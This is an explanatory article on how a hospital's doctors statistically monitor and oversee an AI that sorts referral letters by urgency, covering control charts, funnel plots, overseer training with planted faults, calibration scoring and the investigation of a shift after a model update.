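None of these weeks comes near the lower limit of 72 letters, and no eight weeks in a row are below 100. The running total still passes 47 in week nine. With these settings, the running-total chart takes about ten weeks on average to detect a fall to 9%, and it gives false alarms about as rarely as the ordinary chart's lower limit does. The ordinary chart is better for detecting sudden failures, such as an AI that marks only 60 letters urgent in one week, so the hospital should use both.

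This method matters even more for the miss rate, because the counts are so small. With 81 graded letters a week and a true miss rate of 1%, the doctors expect less than one miss. The usual formula for the upper limit isn't accurate for such rare events. It gives a limit of 4.3%, so four misses would be a signal, but four or more would happen by chance about once in 110 weeks. Mohammed and colleagues advise calculating exact limits from the binomial distribution in such cases. This raises the threshold to five misses, which would happen by chance about once in 14 years.

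Under that rule, if the miss rate doubles to 2%, the doctors will wait about 43 weeks on average for a signal. A cumulative sum chart with equally rare false alarms would take roughly 14 weeks, or roughly eight if the doctors accept a false alarm about every two years. Even in eight weeks, 144 urgent letters will have gone to the routine pile, twice as many as the doctors had agreed to accept. They would have to read more letters to detect the change sooner.

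### Comparing clinics

Managers often want to know which clinic is doing worst, and a league table shows this by ranking them. Suppose the AI sorts letters for five clinics with a similar mix of patients and should mark about 10% of each clinic's letters urgent.

| Clinic | Letters | Marked urgent | Limits at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20% | 0% to 21.6% |
| B | 100 | 16% | 1% to 19% |
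| C | 1,000 | 13.5% | 7.2% to 12.8% |
| D | 400 | 11% | 5.5% to 14.5% |
| E | 250 | 8% | 4.3% to 15.7% |

Only clinic C is outside its control limits, although it is in the middle of the ranking. Clinic A has the highest rate, 20%, but it has so few letters that this rate is within its limits. A manager who saw only the ranking would probably investigate A first.

A funnel plot shows this at a glance. Each clinic is a dot, plotted by its number of letters and its rate, and the limits narrow as the number of letters grows. A clinic that mostly treats chest patients would need its own center line at 20%, or it would look like an outlier because its patients are sicker.

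Real rankings can be just as unreliable. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter examined 52 British fertility clinics. The clinics' birth rates differed significantly, but their ranks were very uncertain.

Researchers have also tested whether funnel plots lead to better decisions. One early experiment was *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004). *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* (Anell, Hagberg and colleagues, 2017) gave 221 decision-makers in Swedish healthcare one format or the other. They looked at four measures of cancer care and decided for each of 12 to 16 hospitals whether to do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. Those with league tables wanted to act in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for those with funnel plots. On average, the actions based on funnel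 plots were more appropriate, but people who used them also more often failed to act when they should have.

Switching to funnel plots can reduce pointless investigations, but it can also prevent some necessary ones. If asking a clinic for more information takes one phone call, a hospital may prefer to make a few unnecessary calls rather than miss a problem.

Finding the unusual clinic is also easier than deciding what to do about it. *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) reports two experiments with members of the public and hospital staff. One compared funnel plots with league tables, and the other compared charts over time with and without control limits. In both, people identified outlying data more accurately when they had the limits, but the charts helped much less with questions such as where to go for treatment or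 whether to investigate. Doctors who can read a control chart may still need a procedure for responding to alarms.

### Too many charts

A dashboard with 40 measures will produce false alarms even if every measure is stable. With limits set at three standard deviations, each measure has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm in a given week. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.9973^40, or about 10%. With the 95% limits that many people are more used to, it is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

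| | Limits at three standard deviations | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a week | 10% | 87% |
| Expected false alarms in a year | 6 | 104 |

Doctors who face two false alarms a week will soon stop looking into them. In practice, the measures aren't independent, since a bad week for chest letters also raises the hospital's total. False alarms are therefore more likely to arrive together, and several at once can look like strong evidence when they all come from the same letters. *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (2011) discusses the problem for regulators who monitor many series of data from large numbers of hospital organizations.

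How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on how many of the measures have changed. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, from the same online textbook, reports a simulation of 2,000 charts with 24 points each. In half of them, the average shifted by two standard deviations halfway through. Two rules about runs of points detected 885 of the 1,000 real shifts and gave a false signal on 73 of the 1,000 stable charts. If only two of the hospital's 40 measures have shifted, even these good rules will flag an average of 1.8 real shifts and 2.8 stable measures, so about 60% of the alarms will be false.

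The hospital can limit this by naming a few main measures in advance, such as the miss rate and the urgent rate, and investigating any alarm on those. For the other measures, the doctors might wait for a second unusual week before investigating. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts* notes that isolated outliers in healthcare data often come from data or sampling errors.

Hospital boards have often had plenty of charts but few that showed the role of chance. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined the board papers of 30 randomly chosen English hospital trusts from 2013 and 2014. The typical paper was 148 pages long. Of 589 charts about quality and safety, only 88 (15%) indicated how much variation to expect from chance, and 13 of the 30 papers had no such chart. Only six of the 72 charts with control limits stated where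 the limits were, so board members couldn't tell how often to expect a false alarm from the other 66.

In one of the papers, a plain line chart showed readmissions peaking in December, which might have led a board member to ask for an investigation. When Schmidtke and colleagues added control limits, the December peak was within them, but the figure for May was unusually low. The board might have learned more by asking what went right in May.

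Practice in England has since improved. NIHR ARC West Midlands' *Statistic​al process control charts for clearer data presentation* reports that many boards are switching from reports that color each measure red, amber or green to control charts. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024), a later trial of chart training, found that use of the charts rose in both trained and untrained hospitals.

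Some dashboards list only the measures that software has flagged, so that people don't have to look at everything. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects what people examine. They asked 16 people who build machine learning models to check two imaginary companies' employee-rating models for bias against groups such as Hispanic men. For each company, the software had flagged 12 measures as possibly biased.

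Every participant used two displays. One showed all the measures and highlighted 12 of them, while the other listed only those 12 and showed the rest if the participant clicked on a group's name. Participants then bookmarked whatever they wanted to investigate further.

| | All measures, 12 highlighted | List of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures bookmarked | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Other measures bookmarked | 2.3 | 0.6 |
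| Share of bookmarks that the software had flagged | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Minutes spent | 7.7 | 6.6 |

With the list, participants bookmarked about a quarter as many unflagged measures as they did without it, even though the researchers had told them how to see the rest. The differences in time and in flagged measures could have been due to chance. The study was small, and it didn't establish which of the bookmarked measures were real problems. But participants often had good reasons for going beyond the software's choices. One looked for errors that would do the most harm, such as wrongly rating someone as below standard. Another noticed that a group with low accuracy had few examples in the training data.

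The hospital's software might similarly flag a statistically unusual rate of skin letters but leave out two missed strokes because two is too few to be significant, even though a doctor would want to see them. Some of Law and colleagues' participants found the full display overwhelming, and participants were split almost evenly between the two designs. With 40 measures, the hospital can probably show them all and highlight the ones outside their limits. With 400, it would need a shorter list, and someone would have to check the unlisted measures on a fixed schedule.

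## Training overseers and keeping their judgment calibrated

The hospital's doctors already know which letters are urgent. To oversee the AI, they also have to estimate a rate from a sample, read a control chart and know how far to trust their own conclusions. A course could teach these skills in five parts, each building on the earlier ones.

| Part | Exercise at the hospital | What a trainee should then be able to do |
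|---|---|---|
| Chance and sample size | Draw many samples of 50 and 300 letters from a pile with a known miss rate | Judge whether one more miss than last week means anything |
| Base rates as counts | Work out how many alarms would be real across 1,000 imaginary hospitals | Estimate how often an alarm is false |
| The AI's known weak areas | Read letters that the AI gets wrong, grouped by type | Choose which letters to sample more heavily |
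| Chart reading | Mark the signals on the hospital's own old charts | Separate a real change from noise |
| Practice with planted faults | Review months of records, some with faults added | Find faults early without raising many false alarms |

A few searches of the medical database PubMed and the preprint server arXiv found no trial of such a course, or of any other training in aggregate oversight of AI. Researchers have tested several parts of such a course separately, though mostly on other tasks.

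### Lessons about chance

The evidence is strongest for the first part. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) tested what people could learn in 25 minutes. Some of the 347 participants read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw samples of one, then four, then 25 gumballs from an urn that was 70% blue and 30% red. They could see the larger samples come closer to the true mix. Others read three everyday problems with worked answers, and another group did both.

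Everyone then wrote answers to a set of new problems. In one, a traveler plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which is better.

| Training | Answers that used an idea about chance | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| A short definition only | 44% | 58% |
| Reading and urn | 56% | 67% |
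| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The short definition made almost no difference, so the longer lessons did more than remind people of something they already knew. People also applied what they learned to other subjects. The worked examples covered only objectively measurable things, but those who read them improved just as much on questions about personal impressions, such as which college a student would like better.

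Some trainees became too quick to object to sample size. On three of the seven problems that could reveal this, about 16% of trained people wrongly objected that a sample was too small, compared with about 10% of untrained people. Some of those samples were large but biased. A newly trained doctor might likewise dismiss a sound sample of 1,050 letters, or ask for more letters when the flaw is that they all came from one clinic.

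Participants took this test immediately after the lesson. To find out whether people use statistics when nothing reminds them to, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 male students from an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last. The caller pretended to be running a survey about sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next season. A good answer is that an exceptional first year is partly luck.

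The share of students who gave an answer of this kind rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. Two other questions showed no effect. The course helped, but at the end of it most students still explained the rookie's decline without mentioning chance.

Longer training may have a larger effect. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning. Yet the psychologists who overestimated what ten more participants could show used statistics in their work. Trainees at the hospital should therefore learn the general rule and then practice it on referral letters, where they will need to notice that it applies.

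The second part of the course is about base rates. Suppose an AI has a fault in 2% of weeks, and a chart gives an alarm in 80% of the weeks with a fault and 5% of the weeks without one. Only about 25% of the alarms are real, though many people would guess that most are. Counts make this easier to see. Of 1,000 hospitals with the same AI and chart, 20 have a fault this week, and 16 of those get an alarm. The other 980 have no fault, but 49 of them also get an alarm, so 16 of the 65 alarms are real.

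Printing such counts on the dashboard may not be enough. When Kaplan and Du gave statistics students a conditional probability problem in a different format, the new format alone had no effect. Trainees should practice turning percentages into counts themselves, because the next vendor's report will probably use percentages.

### Where the AI is known to fail

Doctors can also learn which kinds of cases a particular AI handles badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers. Each worker classified 30 hotel reviews (as real or fake), satellite images or bird photographs. One group worked alone, and a second saw answers from a simulated AI. A third saw the same answers with a warning on the ten items in the AI's weak areas, such as a note that it was only 20% accurate on that type of item.

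With the reviews and the birds, people who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the warnings themselves helped. With the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference overall.

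The AI often confused two species of woodpecker, and people who were warned about this corrected its mistakes because they could tell the birds apart. Warning people that the AI was likely to be wrong about very short hotel reviews didn't help them judge those reviews, probably because they still couldn't tell which were fake. They improved mainly on the other reviews, where they followed the AI more often.

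In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search for situations in which people misjudge whether to follow an AI's advice. They recorded when people followed the advice and when they ignored it. An algorithm then found groups of similar cases in which people had chosen wrongly, and a language model described each group in words. New participants learned these descriptions in an introductory lesson called onboarding.

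One task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own. Together they were right 77.2% of the time without the lesson and 82.6% with it. With a similar lesson based on an older method of finding weak areas, the figure was 80.4%, which was not significantly better than with no lesson. The lesson's benefit thus seemed to depend on finding the right weak areas.

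On a second task, with multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5, the lesson had no effect. People scored 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues think one reason is that the AI's written explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people already had a clue about when to doubt it. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants had to describe the AI's weak areas themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did made significantly better decisions.

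Both experiments tested decisions about single cases, but an overseer would use the same knowledge to monitor the system as a whole. If the hospital's AI often misreads scanned handwriting, the doctors can draw a separate sample of handwritten letters every month and show the results on their own line of the dashboard. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions of such failures short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what people should do about them. They also suggest updating the descriptions with each new version of the model.

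A list of an AI's weak areas can make overseers trust it too much elsewhere. Cabrera's participants relied more on the AI when an item had no warning, which was sensible because the simulated AI was 95% accurate on those items. At the hospital, nobody knows whether the list is complete, so the doctors still need their random sample.

General lessons about AI don't appear to fully protect doctors from being misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

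Physicians with correct suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

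### Chart training in English hospitals

The largest test of the fourth part of the course comes from Making Data Count, a program in England's National Health Service that teaches hospitals to use control charts. Analysts attend a three-hour session and board members a 90-minute one, and both work with their own hospital's data. In an earlier study, control charts were nine times as common in the board papers of hospitals that trained early as in those of similar untrained hospitals. But the hospitals that signed up first may already have been keener on charts.

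Schmidtke and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial. The program invited 75 hospitals that were not using the method, and 16 agreed. Eight were assigned to immediate training and eight to a waiting list. One hospital in the first group withdrew, leaving 15. The researchers compared each hospital's board papers from before the training with papers from about five months afterwards, using matching months for the hospitals on the waiting list.

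| | Trained hospitals | Waiting hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Number that took part | 7 | 8 |
| Hospitals that used more control charts | 7 | 4 |
| Average rise in control charts as a share of all quality and safety charts | 30 points | 29 points |
| The same, without summary icons | 6 points | 24 points |

Each icon in the last row stands for a control chart kept outside the board papers. After adjusting for the hospitals' starting points, Schmidtke and colleagues found that the share of control charts was nine percentage points higher in the trained group, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 points lower to 52 points higher. The trial included so few hospitals, and they differed so much, that it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

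The waiting hospitals also knew something about the program. It had posted its materials online and promoted them at national events, and its icons appeared in the board papers of three waiting hospitals before they had received any training. Schmidtke and colleagues think control charts were spreading throughout England, which left less room for the sessions to make a difference.

The trainees were very positive about the course. Of the 33 who returned a feedback form, 31 (94%) said they had learned something, 32 intended to change what they did, and all 33 expected their hospital to benefit. Twelve of the 33 worked at waiting hospitals, which received the training after the researchers had collected their board papers. A hospital that judged its course by such forms would consider it a success even if the course had changed nothing.

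Counting charts is a better test than asking people whether they enjoyed a session, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands the charts. The researchers found that only one of the 131 text boxes accompanying charts explained where the limits had been set, and about a quarter suggested something to do. The hospital's trainees need a test in which they have to say what a chart means and someone else knows the right answer.

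### Records with planted faults

Trainees' own confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a similar problem among clinicians who used an AI tool to diagnose autism. They were right 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't follow the tool's accuracy.

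The hospital could test trainees on records with planted faults, so that the right answers are known. It could copy 40 old three-month records of the AI's work, each with its dashboard and graded letters, and add a fault to 20 of them. In one record, the AI might start to miss urgent letters from a single clinic in week four. In another, the total miss rate might stay flat while the rate for skin letters doubles. The trainees see one week at a time and can raise an alarm at any time, but they have to say what they think is wrong, and they get no credit for a correct alarm with the wrong reason.

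Suppose three doctors take the test.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 20 | 18 | 12 | 17 |
| False alarms, in 20 records without a fault | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Typical time from the start of the fault to the alarm | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Doctor A looks best on faults found and time to detection, but only because A raises an alarm about almost everything. The last row combines the first two. If *H* is the share of faults found and *F* is the share of sound records that led to a false alarm,

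*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of about zero. By this measure B is better than A at telling faulty records from sound ones, and could find more faults by being a little less cautious. A needs more practice at recognizing noise. C can start work.

The hospital should measure detection time by how many weeks of records an overseer needs to detect a problem, because how fast they work at the screen can be a misleading measure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

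Twenty faults are also too few for a precise pass mark. B found 12, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%. Before the hospital draws conclusions, B should take a second set with new faults, since B may remember the old ones.

The hospital should also begin the test with several sound records, because a fault at the start would warn trainees to be suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the mammogram study with 27 radiologists, in which the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

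It is becoming common to recommend training overseers with planted errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, for example, recommends that clinicians practice with deliberately wrong AI advice and make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, but it doesn't test whether this works.

Even a good test can't fully imitate the job, because half of its records contain a fault, while real faults may appear once or twice a year. People search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything. After the course, the hospital could occasionally add a faulty record to the doctors' normal monthly review and tell them afterwards. It must put the invented faults in a copy of the records and keep a list of them, so that nobody suspends the AI or calls a patient because of one.

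### Predicting next month's figures

A doctor who passes the test in January may have a mistaken picture of how the AI behaves by June. The hospital can check for this by asking its overseers to predict what the dashboard will show.

1. At the end of each month, every doctor privately writes down a range for each of five figures, such as the number of letters marked urgent and the number of misses in the graded sample. The doctor should be 90% sure that each range will contain the result.
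2. The doctor also gives a probability for a few yes-or-no events, such as five or more misses in the sample.
3. When the month is over, the hospital compares the predictions with the results and gives each doctor a score.
4. The doctors discuss the figures that surprised them and write new predictions.

The ranges have to allow for chance in the sample as well as changes in the AI. Even if a doctor knew the true miss rate was exactly 1%, a 90% range for the misses among the month's 350 graded letters would have to run from one to six. The result would fall between two and five only about 72% of the time.

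The simplest check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the result. A doctor who gives ranges for five figures a month will have given 20 in four months. If the doctor is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 90% ranges should contain the result. If only 12 do, coverage is 60% and the doctor is overconfident. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the results were independent, a well-calibrated doctor would get 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 tries. If the doctor's errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges would need to be about twice as wide to reach 90% coverage.

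Coverage of 16 out of 20 would be much less worrying. A well-calibrated doctor would score 16 or lower about 13% of the time, and errors in figures from the same month tend to occur together, which makes low scores more common.

Doctors could achieve high coverage by predicting between zero and 350 misses every month. The hospital can discourage this by using the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance to the nearest end. Lower scores are better. If there are six misses, a range of one to six scores 5, zero to 20 scores 20, and three to four scores 1 + 20 × 2 = 41.

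For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one prediction is

(*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared difference between their predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a doctor gives a 30% chance of five or more misses in June. If that happens, the score for that prediction is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

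The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is zero only if *p* equals *q*. When the true chance is 30%, a doctor who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 50% to be safe can expect 0.25, and one who says 0% can expect 0.30.

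A score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If the true miss rate stays at 1%, five or more misses will occur in about 27% of months, and anyone who predicts 27% every month will have an average score of about 0.20. A doctor who also averages 0.20 knows the long-run rate but hasn't shown any ability to tell a good month from a bad one. The hospital should list this simple forecast's score next to the doctors' scores. It will also need many predictions, because with only 12 in a year, one surprising month can decide who looks best.

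### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service began publishing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that US forecasters could state well-calibrated probabilities for rain and temperature.

Weather forecasters have also tried ranges like those the hospital's doctors would write. Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* describes an experiment in which four experienced forecasters gave ranges for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The experiment compared variable-width ranges with fixed-width ones. The hospital could likewise let its doctors choose between giving a range they are 90% sure of and saying how sure they are of a fixed range, such as two to five misses.

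Physicians have a more mixed record. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. But the physicians recognized which symptoms were better evidence than others, and they appeared to use base rates correctly.

Feedback may partly explain the difference. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year, whereas a physician may never learn what happened to a patient. Physicians also have a reason to overestimate the risk, because missing pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Overseers who grade letters every month would get their results within weeks, but they would have far fewer predictions to learn from than a forecaster,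 and the same temptation as physicians to exaggerate a danger.

Ordinary feedback may not be enough to correct overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five clues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom looked at it, and they were less accurate than the equation and highly overconfident. In two experiments, neither telling them the correct answers nor giving them feedback on their calibration reduced the overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did reduce it, and people then used the equation more and made better judgments.

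The hospital therefore has reason not to assume that doctors will correct themselves once they have seen the June figures. Someone should go through the eight failures with the doctor who got 12 out of 20 and ask for wider ranges the next month. If the doctor's ranges still contain only 60% of the results by autumn, the feedback isn't working and the hospital should try something else.

Instruction can help too. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events, such as elections and conflicts. A short training module on probability and common errors of judgment made the volunteers' forecasts more accurate, as measured by Brier scores. This result is encouraging because the questions were varied and nobody yet knew the answers. But people who volunteer to forecast politics may be more willing to study probability than doctors whose department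 requires the training.

### Feedback on the overseers' own work

Hospitals have long given doctors reports on how their work compares with a standard, a practice known as audit and feedback. The standard summary of the evidence is *Audit and feedback*, a 2025 review by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. The review included 292 randomized studies, 177 of which compared feedback with a control group on outcomes that the reviewers could combine.

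Across these 177 studies, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between zero and 8.6 points. The average was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) when the reviewers gave more weight to larger samples and accounted for studies that reported several outcomes. If doctors had been following a guideline for 60% of their patients, an average improvement would raise this to about 66%.

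The effect tended to be larger when

- performance was poor to begin with
- the report covered the individual's work rather than the team's
- it compared the person with top performers or a benchmark
- a respected local colleague was involved
- the feedback was interactive, not just a lecture or a written report
- it came with help and a specific plan for improvement.

Most of these patterns come from comparing separate studies, so other differences between the studies could explain them. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback do support showing people how their peers perform and helping them pick out the most important problems.

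Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which complicates a hospital's plan to score its overseers every month. People may stop reading a report that arrives every month, or researchers may have chosen repeated feedback for habits that were harder to change. The hospital could collect predictions monthly but discuss each doctor's record once a quarter, and check whether the scores improve.

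The Cochrane review measured professionals' own practice, most often which drugs they prescribed and which tests they ordered, so it doesn't show that feedback makes people better at judging an AI. An overseer's task is also harder to score than a prescription, because nobody knows the AI's true miss rate. That is another reason to use planted faults, since the hospital knows the answer for those.

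A useful report to one of the hospital's doctors might therefore be short. It could show that the doctor found two of last quarter's five planted faults, while their best colleague found four, and that all three missed faults affected a single specialty and hardly changed the hospital's total. The colleague who runs the course could then go through those records with the doctor, and they could agree that next quarter the doctor will check the specialties before the total.

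## Investigating a warning and deciding what to change

One Monday, the hospital's dashboard shows that the AI marked 14% of last week's 1,000 letters urgent. The expected rate is 10% and the upper control limit is 12.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

The doctors can't yet tell how bad this is. If the 40 extra letters are false alarms, the total is now about 49 out of 140, or 35%. That is well over the doctors' limit of 20%, and urgent patients are waiting behind patients who aren't urgent. If more patients really are seriously ill, the AI may be sorting as well as ever, but the miss rate will have risen to about 1.5% because there are more urgent letters, as in a bad winter.

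Some warnings deserve a stronger response than others. HQIP's *Detection and management of outliers for national clinical audits* (2026), guidance for audits that compare hospitals' results, separates alerts from more serious alarms. England's regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), accepts that an alert may be due to chance alone. For an alarm, it expects to see plans for action, but it usually doesn't step in if the hospital responds properly. The CQC also handles warnings about high death rates for particular conditions. Aylin's *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* reports that by September 2012 the CQC had closed 447 of these and taken up 292 with the hospitals.

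### The order of investigation

*A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) recommends starting with the data. It describes a pyramid model that the Australian state of Queensland built into its monitoring of hospital deaths. Investigators start at the base by checking the data, then consider the patients, the hospital's resources and its way of working, and finally individual staff. They move up a level only if they haven't been able to explain the figures at the lower ones. This order puts the easier checks first and makes it less likely that someone will blame a colleague when the cause is a recording error.

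Mohammed and Stevens investigated the Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust in England, whose mortality ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. The ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number predicted by a statistical model, times 100. Deaths had hardly changed, but the predicted number had fallen, especially at one of the trust's two hospitals. Either that hospital's patients were less ill than before, or staff were recording fewer of their illnesses, so the model was underestimating their risk.

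The patients were about as old as before and were staying longer, so they were probably not healthier. But staff were entering fewer diagnoses per patient. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that this explained part of the jump, though they couldn't say how much.

The referral hospital's doctors can work through five possible causes in a similar order.

The warning could come from a data error. A 14% rate of urgent letters could mean 140 out of 1,000, or 100 out of 714 because a failed upload lost 286 routine letters. A clerk compares the totals with the booking system, looks for duplicates and finds nothing wrong.

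**A changed mix of patients.** There were 200 chest letters, 200 skin letters and 600 others that week, instead of the usual 150, 250 and 600. At the expected rates, the AI should have marked 40 + 8 + 60 = 108 urgent. The new mix therefore explains only eight of the 40 extra urgent letters. The upper limit for a week with this mix is about 137, so 140 is still a signal.

This sum is important because a changed mix is an easy excuse. Marshall and Mohammed (2007) studied ten years of heart bypass surgery in New York State in *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*. They found that a hospital's mix of patients rarely changed from one year to the next, and when it did, it rarely had much effect on the death rate. Weekly referrals probably vary more than planned surgery, though.

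The doctors break down the week's letters by day. On Monday and Tuesday the AI marked 40 of 400 letters urgent (10%), and from Wednesday to Friday it marked 100 of 600 (17%). The vendor hasn't changed its own software, but it learns that the company supplying the underlying language model updated the model on Tuesday night.

**Changed use by staff.** On Wednesday, staff may also have started to use the AI differently. For example, if one clinic had begun attaching each patient's full history to the letter, the AI might have reacted to old illnesses. But the rise appears in every clinic, and staff say nothing changed.

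To check whether the model itself has changed, the doctors resubmit 1,000 letters from a normal week last month. The old version had marked 100 of them urgent, and the new version marks the same 100 and 35 more. The letters are identical, so a change in the patients or staff can't explain the difference.

The doctors then read those 35 letters and find that 28 could have waited, but seven were urgent letters that the old version had missed. Since the old version missed about nine a week, the new one probably misses about two, a miss rate of roughly 0.2%. But about 37 of the 135 letters it marks urgent, or 27%, are false alarms, so it is now too cautious for the hospital's limits.

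### Comparing the possible actions

The doctors have several options. At three minutes a letter, they might compare as follows.

| Action | Time to take effect | Ease of undoing it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold for "urgent" | Hours or days | Easy | Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses |
| Return to the previous version | Hours, if the vendor still has it | Easy | Losing the update's improvements |
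| Stop using the AI for some letters, such as those about children | Same day | Easy | About 7 hours of reading a week |
| Bring back single-decision review for a group, such as routine chest letters | Same day | Easy | About 6 hours of reading a week, with a risk of automation bias |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Hard, unless the vendor keeps the old version | New grading and testing, and possibly new faults |
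| Suspend the AI | Same day | Easy | About 50 hours of reading a week |

Raising the threshold suits this case, because the AI still distinguishes urgent letters from routine ones but its current threshold is too low. Suppose that with a higher threshold it marks 115 of the resubmitted letters urgent, 20 of them wrongly, and misses five urgent ones. The false alarm rate falls to 17% and the miss rate is 0.6%, both within tolerance. The doctors should confirm this on another week's letters, because they chose the threshold to fit these.

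A threshold won't help if the AI overlooks symptoms at the end of a letter, because it will give some very urgent letters low scores. The AI needs retraining, and in the meantime the doctors can either stop using it for the affected letters or review each of its decisions. The reading takes about as long either way. If they review each decision, letters the AI marks urgent still go straight to the front of the queue, but a "routine" label may sway the doctor. If nobody can tell which letters are affected, suspending the AI is safer.

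The doctors can act before they find the cause of a problem. If the AI sends a patient who is coughing blood to the routine pile, they should restrict or suspend the AI that day and investigate afterwards. If the miss rate has been 3% every month for a year, there may be no particular cause to find, and the doctors should look for a better system instead of searching for a week when something went wrong.

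### Reopening past cases

A new threshold only helps future patients. The patients whose seven urgent letters were missed last month may still be in the routine queue, and the hospital should call them at once, even though the miss rate that week was within tolerance. The doctors now know which letters those seven were, and they had accepted nine misses a week because they couldn't tell which letters were being missed.

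There are probably more such patients. If the doctors run the past 12 weeks' routine letters through the new version, it should flag about 35 a week, or 420 in all. Reading these would take 21 hours and might turn up 84 patients who need an earlier appointment. The hospital should tell these patients and their family doctors what happened, and record whether the delay harmed anyone. The doctors would still miss about two patients a week whose letters both versions misclassify.

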